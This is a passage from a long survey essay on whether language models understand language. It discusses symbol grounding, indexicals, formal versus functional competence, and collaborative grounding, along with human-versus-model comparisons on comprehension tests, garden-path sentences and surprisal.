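| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Both people take "dog" the same way |
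| Epistemic | A word and stored information | "Dog" and a database of facts about dogs |

Communicative grounding is the same as conversational grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds only connect representations to other representations. Relational grounding, for example, does not determine which of many equally coherent networks of concepts fits our world. The two allow a possible exception for words like "and", whose meaning may lie entirely in how they combine statements. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this exception because an electrical circuit can follow the same rules as "and" without meaning anything.

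Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensorimotor grounding isn't enough. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict these recordings. The model's words would have rich connections to sights, sounds and movements, but it would still have only records of other people's contact with the world, as a text-only model does. The recordings would contain far more information than text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière see that as a difference of degree.

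The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke without fire isn't an error, because smoke has no function. Evolution selected certain neurons in the visual system for detecting edges, so a neuron of this kind that fires with no edge in view misrepresents the scene.

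A text-only model could meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote its training text were in contact with the world. Most people can likewise think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. When human raters reward truthful answers, training keeps the internal states that help produce them, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. In a later blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For instance, models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the board position.

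One difficulty is that raters reward what they believe is true, so training might select states that track people's opinions about uranium rather than uranium itself. When those opinions are correct, the two conditions don't easily distinguish these cases. The difficulty matters less for ambiguity, because what people take a word to mean is what a listener needs to know.

On this account, having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding a model's words. Connecting a language model to a robot that carries out its commands doesn't ground them unless training selects internal states because they help the robot succeed. Training may do this in newer systems that learn from images, language and movement together. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's representations could be about the world and still divide it up in ways that match no human concept.

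### "That one" and "over there"

A chain of speakers can connect "Peano" to the same man every time somebody uses the name, but it can't connect "that one" to a particular basket, because the phrase refers to different things on different occasions. Baggio and Murphy make this objection to Mandelkern and Linzen in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They accept the argument for names like "Peano", partly because people need to be able to call a model's statements about him true or false. But they argue that words such as "here", "now", "us" and "that" need a speaker who is somewhere in particular, and they ask where a model is when it produces the word "here".

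Ambiguous words pose a similar problem, because each meaning has its own chain of use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, which suggests that her intention, not the community, determines which of the community's meanings of "bat" applies.

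Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that models form representations of words in context, so the later vectors for "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a model can't separate the readings because it gives "bat" the same vector in every context, but this is true only at the input. Sita's sentence, however, contains little that would help a model tell which reading is meant.

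Expressions also differ in how much they depend on the surrounding situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* separates "pure indexicals", such as "I" and "today", from "true demonstratives", such as "that". The speaker's identity and the date are enough to interpret the first group, and a user can easily type both. "That" also needs a gesture or a special intention, though earlier text can sometimes settle what it refers to, as when a user lists three hotels and then writes "book that last one". Stojnić and colleagues have argued that linguistic rules alone fix what every demonstrative refers to, but Nowak and Michaelson (2019), in *Discourse and method*, reply that this theory still relies on the surroundings in a hidden way.

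The obvious reply to the objection is that someone can describe the scene in words, as people do on the telephone. If a model reads that there are two baskets on the table and Maria is pointing at the tall one, "put it in that one" is no harder to interpret than a line in a novel. Philosophers call the fixed rule that determines what a word like "I" or "that" refers to in each context its "character". *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) explains that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so the rule stays the same while the referent changes. A person who wakes up in a dark room and doesn't know where "here" is still knows what the word means. Similarly, a model could know the rule for "that one" and lack only the scene.

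*Un-considering Contextual Information* (2025) tested whether models know these rules, using reported speech with written context. If Ann says that Tom told her "you won", the quotation marks make "you" refer to Ann. Without them, "you" is the person Ann is talking to. The models tended to follow irrelevant hints in the surrounding story instead of these rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 92% right without quotation marks but did much worse with them. The models almost always took "tomorrow" to mean the day after the speech was reported, even inside a quotation. These models are now out of date, but the text contained everything they needed, so their errors came from misapplying the rules.

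The reply also depends heavily on somebody present, who has to notice Maria's gesture, work out which basket she means and write it down. That person resolves most of the ambiguity before the model receives the description. If the describer leaves this interpretation to the model, they have to guess which details will matter, and the description goes out of date as soon as anyone moves a basket.

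A description may not be equivalent to "that one". *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* (2025) notes that demonstratives keep their referent when we imagine different circumstances, while descriptions may not. "The tallest basket" would have referred to another basket if someone had brought a taller one. The philosopher John Perry illustrated a related gap, between a description and "I", with his story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. His description of the shopper was correct all along, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he realised "I am making a mess."

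These differences matter less for interpreting Maria's words than for taking part in the scene. A model needs only enough information to identify the basket she means, but a system that puts something in the basket, or says "over here" itself, also needs to know its own position relative to the basket.

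## The view that models have some parts of competence and lack others

According to two other views, language models have some parts of competence and lack others. One view distinguishes knowing a language from being able to use it, and the other distinguishes what a speaker can do alone from what takes two people working together.

### Formal without functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) argue that people often confuse language with thought. Readers of fluent text assume a thinking author wrote it, so they overrate the model. Critics make the opposite mistake when they take a model's bad reasoning as proof that it is a bad model of language.

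Formal competence includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" couldn't, and that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. It also includes knowing what words mean and how they combine. Functional competence draws on abilities that people also use without language. Mahowald and colleagues discuss four: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds, and social reasoning. Choosing between two readings of "glasses" can require all of the last three. Mahowald and colleagues count some kinds of pragmatic inference as formal and others as functional.

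The argument for dividing competence this way draws on evidence from the brain. Scans show a network of regions, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, read computer code, listen to music or think about what somebody else believes. Brain damage can also separate these abilities. People with global aphasia lose almost all their language, yet some can still play chess, do sums and handle complicated social situations. People with semantic dementia may still be able to talk but no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when tested with pictures. Because some patients mainly lose language and others mainly lose knowledge, it is harder to argue that language is simply more fragile.

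People use a different network to work out what others are thinking, and it becomes more active when they interpret sarcasm, jokes and indirect speech. This finding is the most relevant to ambiguity because it suggests that people need more than the language network to understand what a speaker means.

Some neuroscientists think this picture relies too heavily on one kind of scan, and others question whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in an adult brain don't show that language and thought developed separately. Mahowald and colleagues themselves provide some evidence for this objection, since children who get access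 to language late also develop social reasoning late.

The objection matters for models because it allows that they could learn functional competence from language. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) points out that models know nothing about pragmatic inference before they train on language, and learn some of it as they learn to produce human-like text. Mahowald and colleagues concede that a text-only model could in principle acquire much of functional competence. The brain evidence therefore shows that one kind of competence can exist without the other, but not that a system that learns one from text must lack the other.

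### Whether the division survives newer models

The evidence on formal competence has held up. The BLiMP benchmark pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, and people pick the grammatical sentence 89% of the time. A model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears reached 86%. On functional competence, Mahowald and colleagues note that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but did badly with three-digit ones, and that GPT-4 failed on larger numbers.

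The test results Millière and Buckner report show that those reasoning failures are out of date. But Mahowald and colleagues also made a narrower claim, that predicting words reliably produces formal competence, while functional competence often needs specialised training or added tools. Hanna and colleagues credit the recent gains in reasoning to intensive post-training, which is roughly what we would expect if that claim is right.

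The two kinds of competence also develop at different times. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed OLMo 2, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The model scored above 80% on every type of BLiMP item within 25 billion tokens. It needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on tasks about what a character believes, and it got worse during training on items where the character's belief was false. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) tracked how much better a model's internal states predict activity in one half of the brain than in the other. This difference appeared between 5 and 13 billion tokens, as the model began to write well-formed prose. The model's scores in school mathematics and common sense showed no matching change.

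Hanna and colleagues looked for the division inside five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, none of which had post-training. They searched for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that can still do a task when the experimenters feed everything outside it signals from a misleading input. They measured how much of the full model's performance a circuit keeps:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

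Here *m* is the full model's score, *m*<sub>∅</sub> is its score when the whole model gets the misleading input, and *m<sub>C</sub>* is the score when only the circuit gets the correct input. A circuit with *F* = 1 does as well as the full model. The circuit used for each task was the smallest found with *F* of at least 0.85. The formal tasks included continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". In one functional task, Alice and Bob go to the store, Alice gives away a bottle of water, and the model has to work out who gets it.

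Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for formal tasks shared few of their connections, although they should share many if models had a language network like the brain's. The median overlap between two formal circuits was 0.15, where 1 means identical, against 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. A second test, which ran one task's circuit on another task, gave more support for a division between formal and functional tasks. The median *F* was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but 0.01 and 0.05 when the circuit and the task were of different kinds. All of these values are low, so the evidence for a division is weak. It also doesn't cover social reasoning, which the researchers left out because the models were too bad at it.

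*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) accepts the broad division but adds that models process even formal tasks very differently from people. A model that scores as well as people on a grammar test may therefore not have a human-like grammar.

### A test with "if"

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested functional competence with sentences whose logic is easy. People usually infer from "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" that there will be no money without mowing. They can infer from "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" that the pizza is there whether or not anyone is hungry. Neither inference follows from logic alone, because a plain "if" leaves open what happens when the condition is false.

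Morosi and colleagues gave 25 models and 313 people short stories in Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish in which the condition was false, such as one where the lawn was still unmowed. People drew the lawn inference more than 88% of the time and the pizza inference 57% of the time. Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the logic closely and mostly drew neither inference. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3, for example, gave the expected answer to 97% of the lawn items but only 17% of the pizza items. They conclude that models have formal competence without fully functional competence.

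The scoring makes this result less decisive. The question was "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€?", and the answer "she doesn't say" is defensible but counts as wrong. Llama 3.3 also had the best average of all 25 models, well ahead of GPT-5, which would be odd if the test measured only ability. Some of the stronger models may have learned to answer such questions strictly. Repeating the test with instructions to answer like an ordinary listener would help show whether they can draw the inferences. The tests date from October and November 2025, so they don't cover models released in 2026.

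A model can also score well on a test without having the competence the test is meant to measure. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-3.5 did better on two logic benchmarks when prompted to avoid logical reasoning.

*Dancing with Deer* (2025) still divides competence into parts that models have and parts they lack, but it places the division within functional competence rather than between good grammar and bad reasoning. It argues that models can show functional competence as far as it depends on written context, but are limited in the part that people get from a lifetime of using language with others. This leaves open whether the limitation comes from lacking a body or from lacking interaction with other people.

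### Language use as joint action

In *Using language* (1996), the psychologist Herbert Clark describes language use as a joint action, which people carry out by coordinating with each other. In his view, if Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers did their steps in separate rooms, they would not be waltzing. Clark also imagines playing his part of a piano duet on an electronic keyboard, once alone and once with a friend. Someone listening only to his part through earphones might notice no difference, although in the duet he adjusted every action to his partner. If he is right, a single good reply from a chatbot can't show whether it is coordinating with anyone. Testing that requires seeing how it responds when its partner does something unexpected.

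Clark distinguishes addressees, for whom a speaker designs an utterance, from overhearers, who must work out its meaning without that help. A text-only model is much like an overhearer during training, because hardly any of the people who wrote its training text had it in mind. It becomes an addressee when someone types a question to it.

On this account, speakers and listeners can resolve ambiguity together. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise their combined effort, so a speaker often says something rough and lets the listener help fix it. One speaker in an experiment described an abstract figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a questioning tone that invited a better description. The listener's reply also shows which reading they took. In a Marx Brothers joke, Groucho says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico's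 question shows that he has misunderstood "meet", which gives Groucho the chance to correct him.

### Recovering from mistakes

Benotti and Blackburn (2021) apply this idea to dialogue systems in *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*. They deny that accurate links between words and perceptions are necessary or sufficient for meaning. Human perception and memory are unreliable, but people still mean things by their words because they sort out the resulting confusions with each other. They argue that if a system did the same when its own perception or memory failed, we would have grounds for saying that its words have meaning.

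They cite research on babies about one year old to show how early this begins. A baby says "doll!" and a puzzled adult hands over all the toys, including the doll. The baby takes the doll and says "doll!" again, as if the adult also had to understand the request.

The systems they tried did much worse. In a text adventure that ran on GPT-2, the player's purse held seven gold coins and, a moment later, eighty-one. When asked how many there really were, the model described an inn. Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot treated "Blender" as the 3D graphics program. When the user corrected it, it replied "Oh, I see", but soon afterwards said that it liked to use the Blender chatbot to make 3D models. It had learned how to acknowledge a correction but not how to stick to it. BlenderBot had trained on Reddit conversations, where people often correct each other, so seeing corrections in text evidently wasn't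 enough for that model.

These are a few conversations with small, old models, so they are weak evidence of what a current assistant would do. Benotti and Blackburn's proposed test is more durable. It counts the mistakes that a system can't recover from while talking with a person, who may be trying to trip it up. The test doesn't require a body, so a text-only model could pass it if developers can find a way to train the skill. This makes the view more optimistic about such models than Bender and Koller's.

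### Learning in opposite directions

In *On General Language Understanding*, Schlangen (2023) arranges the situations in which people use language on a diagram with two axes, one for how much context the parties share and one for how directly they interact. The examples below illustrate the diagram's four corners.

| | Much shared context | Little shared context |
|---|---|---|
| **Little direct interaction** | A letter to a sister | A physics textbook |
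| **Much direct interaction** | "Pass me the glasses" at dinner | A first call to a helpline |

A textbook writer can't rely on readers to interrupt or to know what is on the desk, so nearly everything has to be written out, while people talking over dinner can leave most things unsaid. Children start with this kind of conversation and reach textbooks only after years of schooling. Language technology started with formal writing and is moving towards conversation. Schlangen admits that this difference may not mean anything, and two learners can reach the same place by different routes. But the diagram helps explain why models looked so capable so early. When he wrote, all the large general benchmarks tested textbook-like writing, where a text-only model misses least.

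A chat with an assistant is closest to the helpline call, because the two sides take turns and can correct each other but begin with little in common. Schlangen also doubts that better conversation would resolve every issue. People treat "I understand" as a commitment that someone is accountable for, and he seriously doubts that a machine could make one without people who take responsibility for it.

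### What the four views predict

The most useful differences between the views concern five questions that experiments can address. Defenders of the views made some of the predictions below, and the rest are inferences from their arguments that a defender might reject.

| Question | Competence needs shared experience | Text carries enough | Formal and functional competence differ | The gap is in coordination |
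|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do people fare without context? | Still better than models, because they bring a lifetime of experience | About as well as models, since both have the same words | Level with models on grammar, ahead on what the speaker intended | Much worse than usual, because they can't check with the speaker |
| What does text teach about the senses? | Little, however much there is | A good deal, because experience shaped what people wrote | Potentially a lot, but with gaps where writers leave out the obvious | No clear prediction |
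| Do models represent several readings? | Only as patterns of words | Yes, and context selects between them | Yes, but they choose between them less reliably | Perhaps, but this helps little unless they check with a partner |
| Do models ask? | Seldom when it matters, because they can't tell what is missing | They can, since text contains many such questions | Unevenly, because asking takes social reasoning | Seldom, unless they have learned to repair misunderstandings |
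| Do images or training help? | Images help somewhat, acting and interacting help more | Images add detail, and training improves the use of what text taught | Targeted training or separate modules help more than extra text | Images alone help little, practice with partners helps most |

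## How people and models compare when both get only the text

Comparisons between people and language models often give people more information. A dinner guest who hears "Pass me the glasses" can see the bottle and infer that the speaker means drinking glasses, while a text-only model receives just the four words. If the guest does better, the reason may be a different kind of competence or just the extra information. Researchers can separate these explanations by taking shared context away from people, or by giving people and models the same text and questions.

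### What people lose without context

In *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding* (1972), the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson tested passages that use ordinary words in grammatical sentences but are very hard to follow. One passage, reprinted on the Psychology Rocks teaching page *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, begins "A newspaper is better than a magazine." It continues with claims that a seashore is better than a street and that birds seldom get too close. The passage is easy to follow once you know it is about making and flying a kite.

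Another passage is about a man who wants a sound to reach somebody far away. It mentions that he could shout and that "a string could break on the instrument". A picture makes sense of it by showing a man in the street playing a guitar to a woman at a high window, with balloons holding up his loudspeaker. According to course slides from Simon Fraser University, listeners who saw the picture before the passage recalled 8.0 of the 14 ideas on average, while those who saw it afterwards or never saw it recalled 3.6. With a passage about washing clothes, hearing the topic first roughly doubled what people remembered.

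Everyone in these experiments had a body and a lifetime of experience, presumably including doing laundry, but that experience didn't help much until they knew it was relevant. This supports the view that readers draw heavily on their own experience to understand a text. However, a phrase like "washing clothes" was enough to bring that experience to mind, and a text-only model can be given the same phrase. The original passages would be a poor test of today's models, because their training data probably includes both the passages and the answers.

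People can also understand a conversation less well because they can't take part in it. In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), Schober and Clark had one person tell another how to arrange a set of abstract figures, with both free to talk as much as they liked. Overhearers listened and tried to arrange the same figures, but couldn't speak. They made more mistakes than the partners, although they had heard every word, and overhearers who missed the early rounds did worse still. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list this among the results that confirm their collaborative theory of conversation. A speaker moves on once her partner has understood, and an overhearer who needs another few words can't ask for them. A later section discusses how far this applies to models.

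Written messages lack tone of voice as well. Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, had students send each other short statements about everyday topics, some sincere and some sarcastic. Senders expected their partners to recognise the tone about 78% of the time, whether by e-mail or by voice. The partners were right 73% of the time by voice but only 56% of the time by e-mail, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Kruger and colleagues argue that senders were overconfident by e-mail because they hear the sarcasm in their heads as they type and find it hard to imagine the words without it.

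These three studies fit the view that understanding is largely a matter of coordination, which predicted that people would do much worse than usual without a partner or a scene. They don't show whether a model would do better or worse than people with the same words.

### A dispute over simple questions

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) tried to write a test easy enough for any competent reader to pass. Its 40 short items used common verbs and no pronouns or negation. In one item, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and participants had to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. The researchers put the questions to 400 people and, between December 2023 and February 2024, to seven models, asking each question three times.

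People answered about 90% of the questions correctly and seldom changed their answers. The models as a group scored close to chance, which is 50% on yes-or-no questions. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language.

The models' average hides large differences between them. GPT-4 got 83% right, Falcon and Llama 2 got 66%, and Google's Bard did worse than chance. An average of one strong model and several weak ones is poor evidence of what a language model can learn. Dentella and colleagues anticipated this objection and compared GPT-4, the best model, with the 51 people who answered everything correctly.

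*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) ran the items again with 120 people. Half saw each statement and its question on the same page, and the other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared. The published version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), added results for GPT-5.

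| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People in the original study | about 90% |
| People in the new study who could reread | 85% |
| People in the new study who could not reread | 73% |
| Falcon-180B (December 2023), one-word answers | 76% |
| GPT-4 (December 2023), one-word answers | 81% |
| o1-mini (released September 2024) | 100% |
| GPT-5 (tested December 2025) | 100% |

Rakshit and colleagues think that reading once is the more natural test, because listeners can't replay speech and readers mostly go back when they have failed to understand. But a model has the whole text available while it answers, so if the aim is to give both sides the same information, the fairer figure for people is the 85% they score when they can reread. GPT-4 falls slightly short of that. The 73% they score after one reading partly measures how well they remember who did what to whom in a list of names. The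 newer models beat people in both conditions.

It is unclear why the new participants who could reread scored five points below the original ones. Rakshit and colleagues say the original average included two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red. Dentella and colleagues say they left these checks out. Even if Rakshit and colleagues are right, the checks made up only 5% of the trials, so perfect answers to them would have raised an average of 89.5% to just 90%, and most of the difference must have another cause.

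### "Was Mary kissed?"

One item shows why people get such simple questions wrong. Its text is "Cleo kissed Alice and Alice was kissed by Mary", followed by "Cleo and Alice were kissed by Mary". The question is "In this context, was Mary kissed?", and the expected answer is no.

The sentences describe Mary kissing two people and never mention anybody kissing her, so a reader who takes them strictly as a list of events will answer no. But kissing, hugging and greeting are usually mutual, so a reader who imagines the scene may well conclude that somebody kissed Mary back. The words "in this context" encourage this reading, although the two sentences are the only context. Dentella and colleagues accept that some people will read "kiss" this way.

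The expected answer, "no", also requires an inference. Nothing in the item rules out that Mary was kissed, so "no" follows only if the reader assumes that the writer has mentioned every kiss. Strictly speaking, the question can't be answered from the text. When the model Mistral gave an answer like that to a similar question about hugging, Dentella and colleagues marked it wrong, even though their own rules counted an evasive answer as correct if it contained no clear error.

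Verbs like these appear in the questions of 40% of the items. People made more mistakes on these items in the original study and in both conditions of the new one, and so did Bard and Gemini. This looks like a shared sensitivity to what usually happens, though probably not every wrong answer reflects good pragmatics. Mixtral, for example, answered that Mary was kissed because she had "engaged in kissing activity", which confuses kissing with being kissed.

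To check Dentella and colleagues' scoring, Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 more people to judge 840 of the models' longer answers. They changed a score only if at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, which would raise the models' accuracy on these answers by about 16 percentage points.

Rakshit and colleagues also compared the probabilities Llama 2 gave to "yes" and "no", rather than its written answers. It gave the expected answer the higher probability on every item, although it had got only 66% right in the original test. This suggests that its mistakes came partly from the way it had to answer. But the comparison with people is less direct with this method, because researchers can't measure the same probabilities in a person who has answered wrongly.

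A similar problem affects the grammar test that opens the original paper. Dentella and colleagues faulted GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for accepting "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine but has no coherent meaning, and for rejecting "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which syntactic theory allows. Goldberg and colleagues found that ordinary speakers did the same, rating the first sentence 4.85 and the second 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings went against the official answer for six of the seven sentences. On such sentences, a model can hardly match both linguists' grammar and ordinary speakers' judgements. GPT-4o came close to the linguists when instructed to answer as an expert in syntax.

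The dispute shows that the original gap depended heavily on the models, the scoring and the chance to reread. This test is therefore no longer evidence that current models can't follow simple sentences, but the results don't show that models understand them as people do. The items test who did what to whom, and to score perfectly a reader must ignore the kind of plausible inference that conversation depends on. GPT-5 may also have seen the items in training, since Rakshit and colleagues wrote new versions of the grammar sentences to avoid this problem but reused the comprehension questions.

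### Sentences that mislead the reader

The beginning of a garden-path sentence suggests a structure that the rest rules out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted, then reach "ran" and have to reinterpret the deer as its subject. A speaker would usually pause after "hunted", and a careful writer would put a comma there, so this is another case where the words alone lack a helpful cue.

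Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and models what such sentences mean. People saw one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds each, then had five seconds to answer a question. Each person saw only one test sentence, so they couldn't learn the pattern. Almost everybody (95.4%) could say whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0% were right on questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?", where the expected answer is no.

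The experiment varied three things to find out why:

- **Word order.** "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" removes the garden path.
- **Plausibility.** Replacing the deer with a child makes it an unlikely thing to hunt.
- **The verb.** "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" makes sense without the dog, because "the boy washed" can mean that he washed himself.

All three factors affected people's accuracy, and plausibility mattered more than word order. The models showed much the same pattern, and larger models matched people more closely in which items were hard for them. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%. The image generator DALL-E 3 made the same kind of mistake when it drew the boy washing the dog.

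Much of what is scored as human error is again ordinary inference. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer to the question about the deer is "not necessarily", but they count only "no" as correct. For 45 sentences of this kind, people scored 13.3% with the misleading order and only 19.1% with the clear one, so the garden path explains about six percentage points. The rest of the errors presumably come from people thinking that a man who is out hunting when a deer runs past is hunting the deer. The sentences about washing are better evidence of real misreading, because "no" is the right answer and word order made a clearer difference.

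The same team tested newer models in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), which covers 31 models and seven kinds of difficult sentence, four of them garden paths. The others include nested sentences like "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", where the reader has to say whom the student liked.

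| | Garden paths | Other difficult sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25.8% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, low thinking effort | 46.8% | 93.7% |
| o3, low thinking effort | 66.5% | 87.3% |

People again saw each word only once, so memory partly explains the large gap on nested sentences. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that garden paths are harder for models because they require a reader to discard an interpretation, not just keep track of many words. With high thinking effort, which lets the model write out much more reasoning before it answers, GPT-5 gained 29 to 55 points on the four kinds of garden path and reached 88.9% across all seven structures.

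People scored 25.8% on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%, so they were reliably choosing the other answer. But some of the expected answers are debatable. After "The policeman saw the lights were off", the question is whether the policeman saw the lights, and the expected answer is no. A model that thinks for longer may be getting better at finding the literal meaning of such a sentence, as the stronger models seemed to do in the tests with "if", which is a useful skill but different from understanding what a speaker probably meant.

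The results don't support the four views' predictions equally. On both sets of questions, people without context lost their lead over the best models, which counts against the prediction that a lifetime of experience would keep them ahead. But the questions were mostly about sentence structure, and the scoring rules penalised the use of experience. People may keep more of an advantage when asked directly what a sentence could mean, as in the AmbiEnt test, which a later section covers.

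### Why predicting words does not explain rereading

Similar answers can come from different processes, so researchers also compare how people and models get through a sentence word by word. They usually measure a word's surprisal, which is how unexpected it is given the words before it:

$$s(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

A word with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in eight has 3 bits. People tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal. According to surprisal theory, garden-path sentences are hard only because the word that reveals the mistake is very unexpected.

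In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read. One of the sentences begins "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation". Readers take "sent" as the main verb until they reach "deserves", and only then realise that somebody sent the file to the suspect. The clear version begins "The suspect who was sent the file".

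They calculated surprisal in 409 ways, using models of several kinds and sizes. For each one, they used ordinary sentences from news and fiction to work out how much reading slows down per bit of surprisal. They then used this rate to predict the extra difficulty of the garden paths. If surprisal is the whole explanation, the rate should be the same for ordinary sentences and garden paths.

| Extra difficulty in garden paths | People, at the revealing word | Closest prediction | People, at the next word | Closest prediction |
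|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the eyes then move forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| How often the eyes go back | 92% more | 8% more | 102% more | 21% more |
| Time before moving on, when the eyes go back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

The models therefore predicted the delay quite well when reading went smoothly, but badly underestimated how often people went back and how long they spent there. A better estimate of surprisal is unlikely to fix this. Even at a generous rate of 12.4 ms per bit, the low end of the effect at the next word would require a difference of about 34 bits between the two versions, which would make the word about 17 billion times less probable in one than in the other. The most surprising word in all the test sentences had a surprisal of only 25 bits.

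Timkey and colleagues also compared words that were equally surprising. After a word with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, readers who went back took an average of 802 ms before moving on in ordinary sentences, but 1,840 ms in garden paths. Surprisal alone can't explain this difference, because it would predict the same time for equally surprising words.

This makes sense because surprisal measures how unlikely a word is, but not how much work it takes to fit the word into the sentence. Suppose a story says "She opened the fridge and took out a trombone". "Trombone" is very unexpected, but it fits the sentence, so a reader can carry on. "Deserves" may be no more unexpected, but it has no place in the structure the reader has built, so the reader has to find the mistake and build a different structure. A model can therefore be excellent at predicting words without accounting for this work.

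Models that predicted text better fit the human data worse. Those with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects, presumably because they assigned a higher probability to the revealing word. Models may underestimate these effects because they track more possible sentence structures at once than people do. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) examines this idea with models that build sentence structures explicitly. Timkey and colleagues included ten such models, which kept between one and 1,000 structures open at once, and the gap between models and people remained in all ten. Models that randomly forget some earlier words, to imitate human memory, did no better.

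What people are doing when they reread is less certain. An earlier version of the study, by Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2025), reported that readers aim for the words that would help them repair the sentence. *Retracing the garden-path* questions whether rereading is so purposeful, since many readers go back and still misunderstand the sentence. The gap between people and models exists either way, but the explanation that people go back to repair the structure depends on whether the earlier version was right.

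The US National Science Foundation's summary, *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, presents the study as a finding about large language models. Most of the models were small by current standards. They included GPT-2, from 2019, and many models of an older type than those behind chatbots. None of them had to say what a sentence meant. The study is therefore strong evidence that human reading involves more than predicting the next word, but it is not evidence that models misunderstand garden-path sentences. A current model's closest equivalent to rereading may be the reasoning it writes before it answers, which helped GPT-5 most on garden-path sentences. Surprisal from a single pass through a sentence can't show whether that reasoning serves the same purpose as rereading.

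## Whether text can supply what people learn through their senses

A reader can work out who deceived whom without ever having seen or touched anything, but other knowledge seems to need a body. When somebody loading a van says "Pass me the light box", "light" could refer to colour or weight, and anyone who has carried boxes will probably think of weight. The views differ on how much of this a text-only model can learn from what people with bodies have written.

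### Testing a model that has no senses

Researchers can't show a colour to a text-only model, so they compare how it treats words with how people do. They may ask it to rate how strongly people experience "flower" through smell, or how similar red is to orange. They can also check whether the vectors that represent words inside the model lie close together for similar colours. They usually measure agreement with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

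To compare whole sets of words, researchers use representational similarity analysis. They measure the distance *d* between every pair of words *i* and *j*, once for people and once for the model, and correlate the two lists of distances:

$$\text{match} = \operatorname{corr}\big(d_{\text{people}}(i,j),\; d_{\text{model}}(i,j)\big)$$

Suppose people perceive six colours as evenly spaced around a wheel, in the order red, orange, yellow, green, blue, violet. The distance between two colours is the number of steps between them by the shorter route. One hypothetical model has the same wheel turned by two places, so its "red" sits where people have yellow. Another has the wheel unturned, but with "orange" and "green" swapped.

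| Pair | People | Turned wheel | "Orange" and "green" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Red and yellow | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red and green | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Green and blue | 1 | 1 | 3 |

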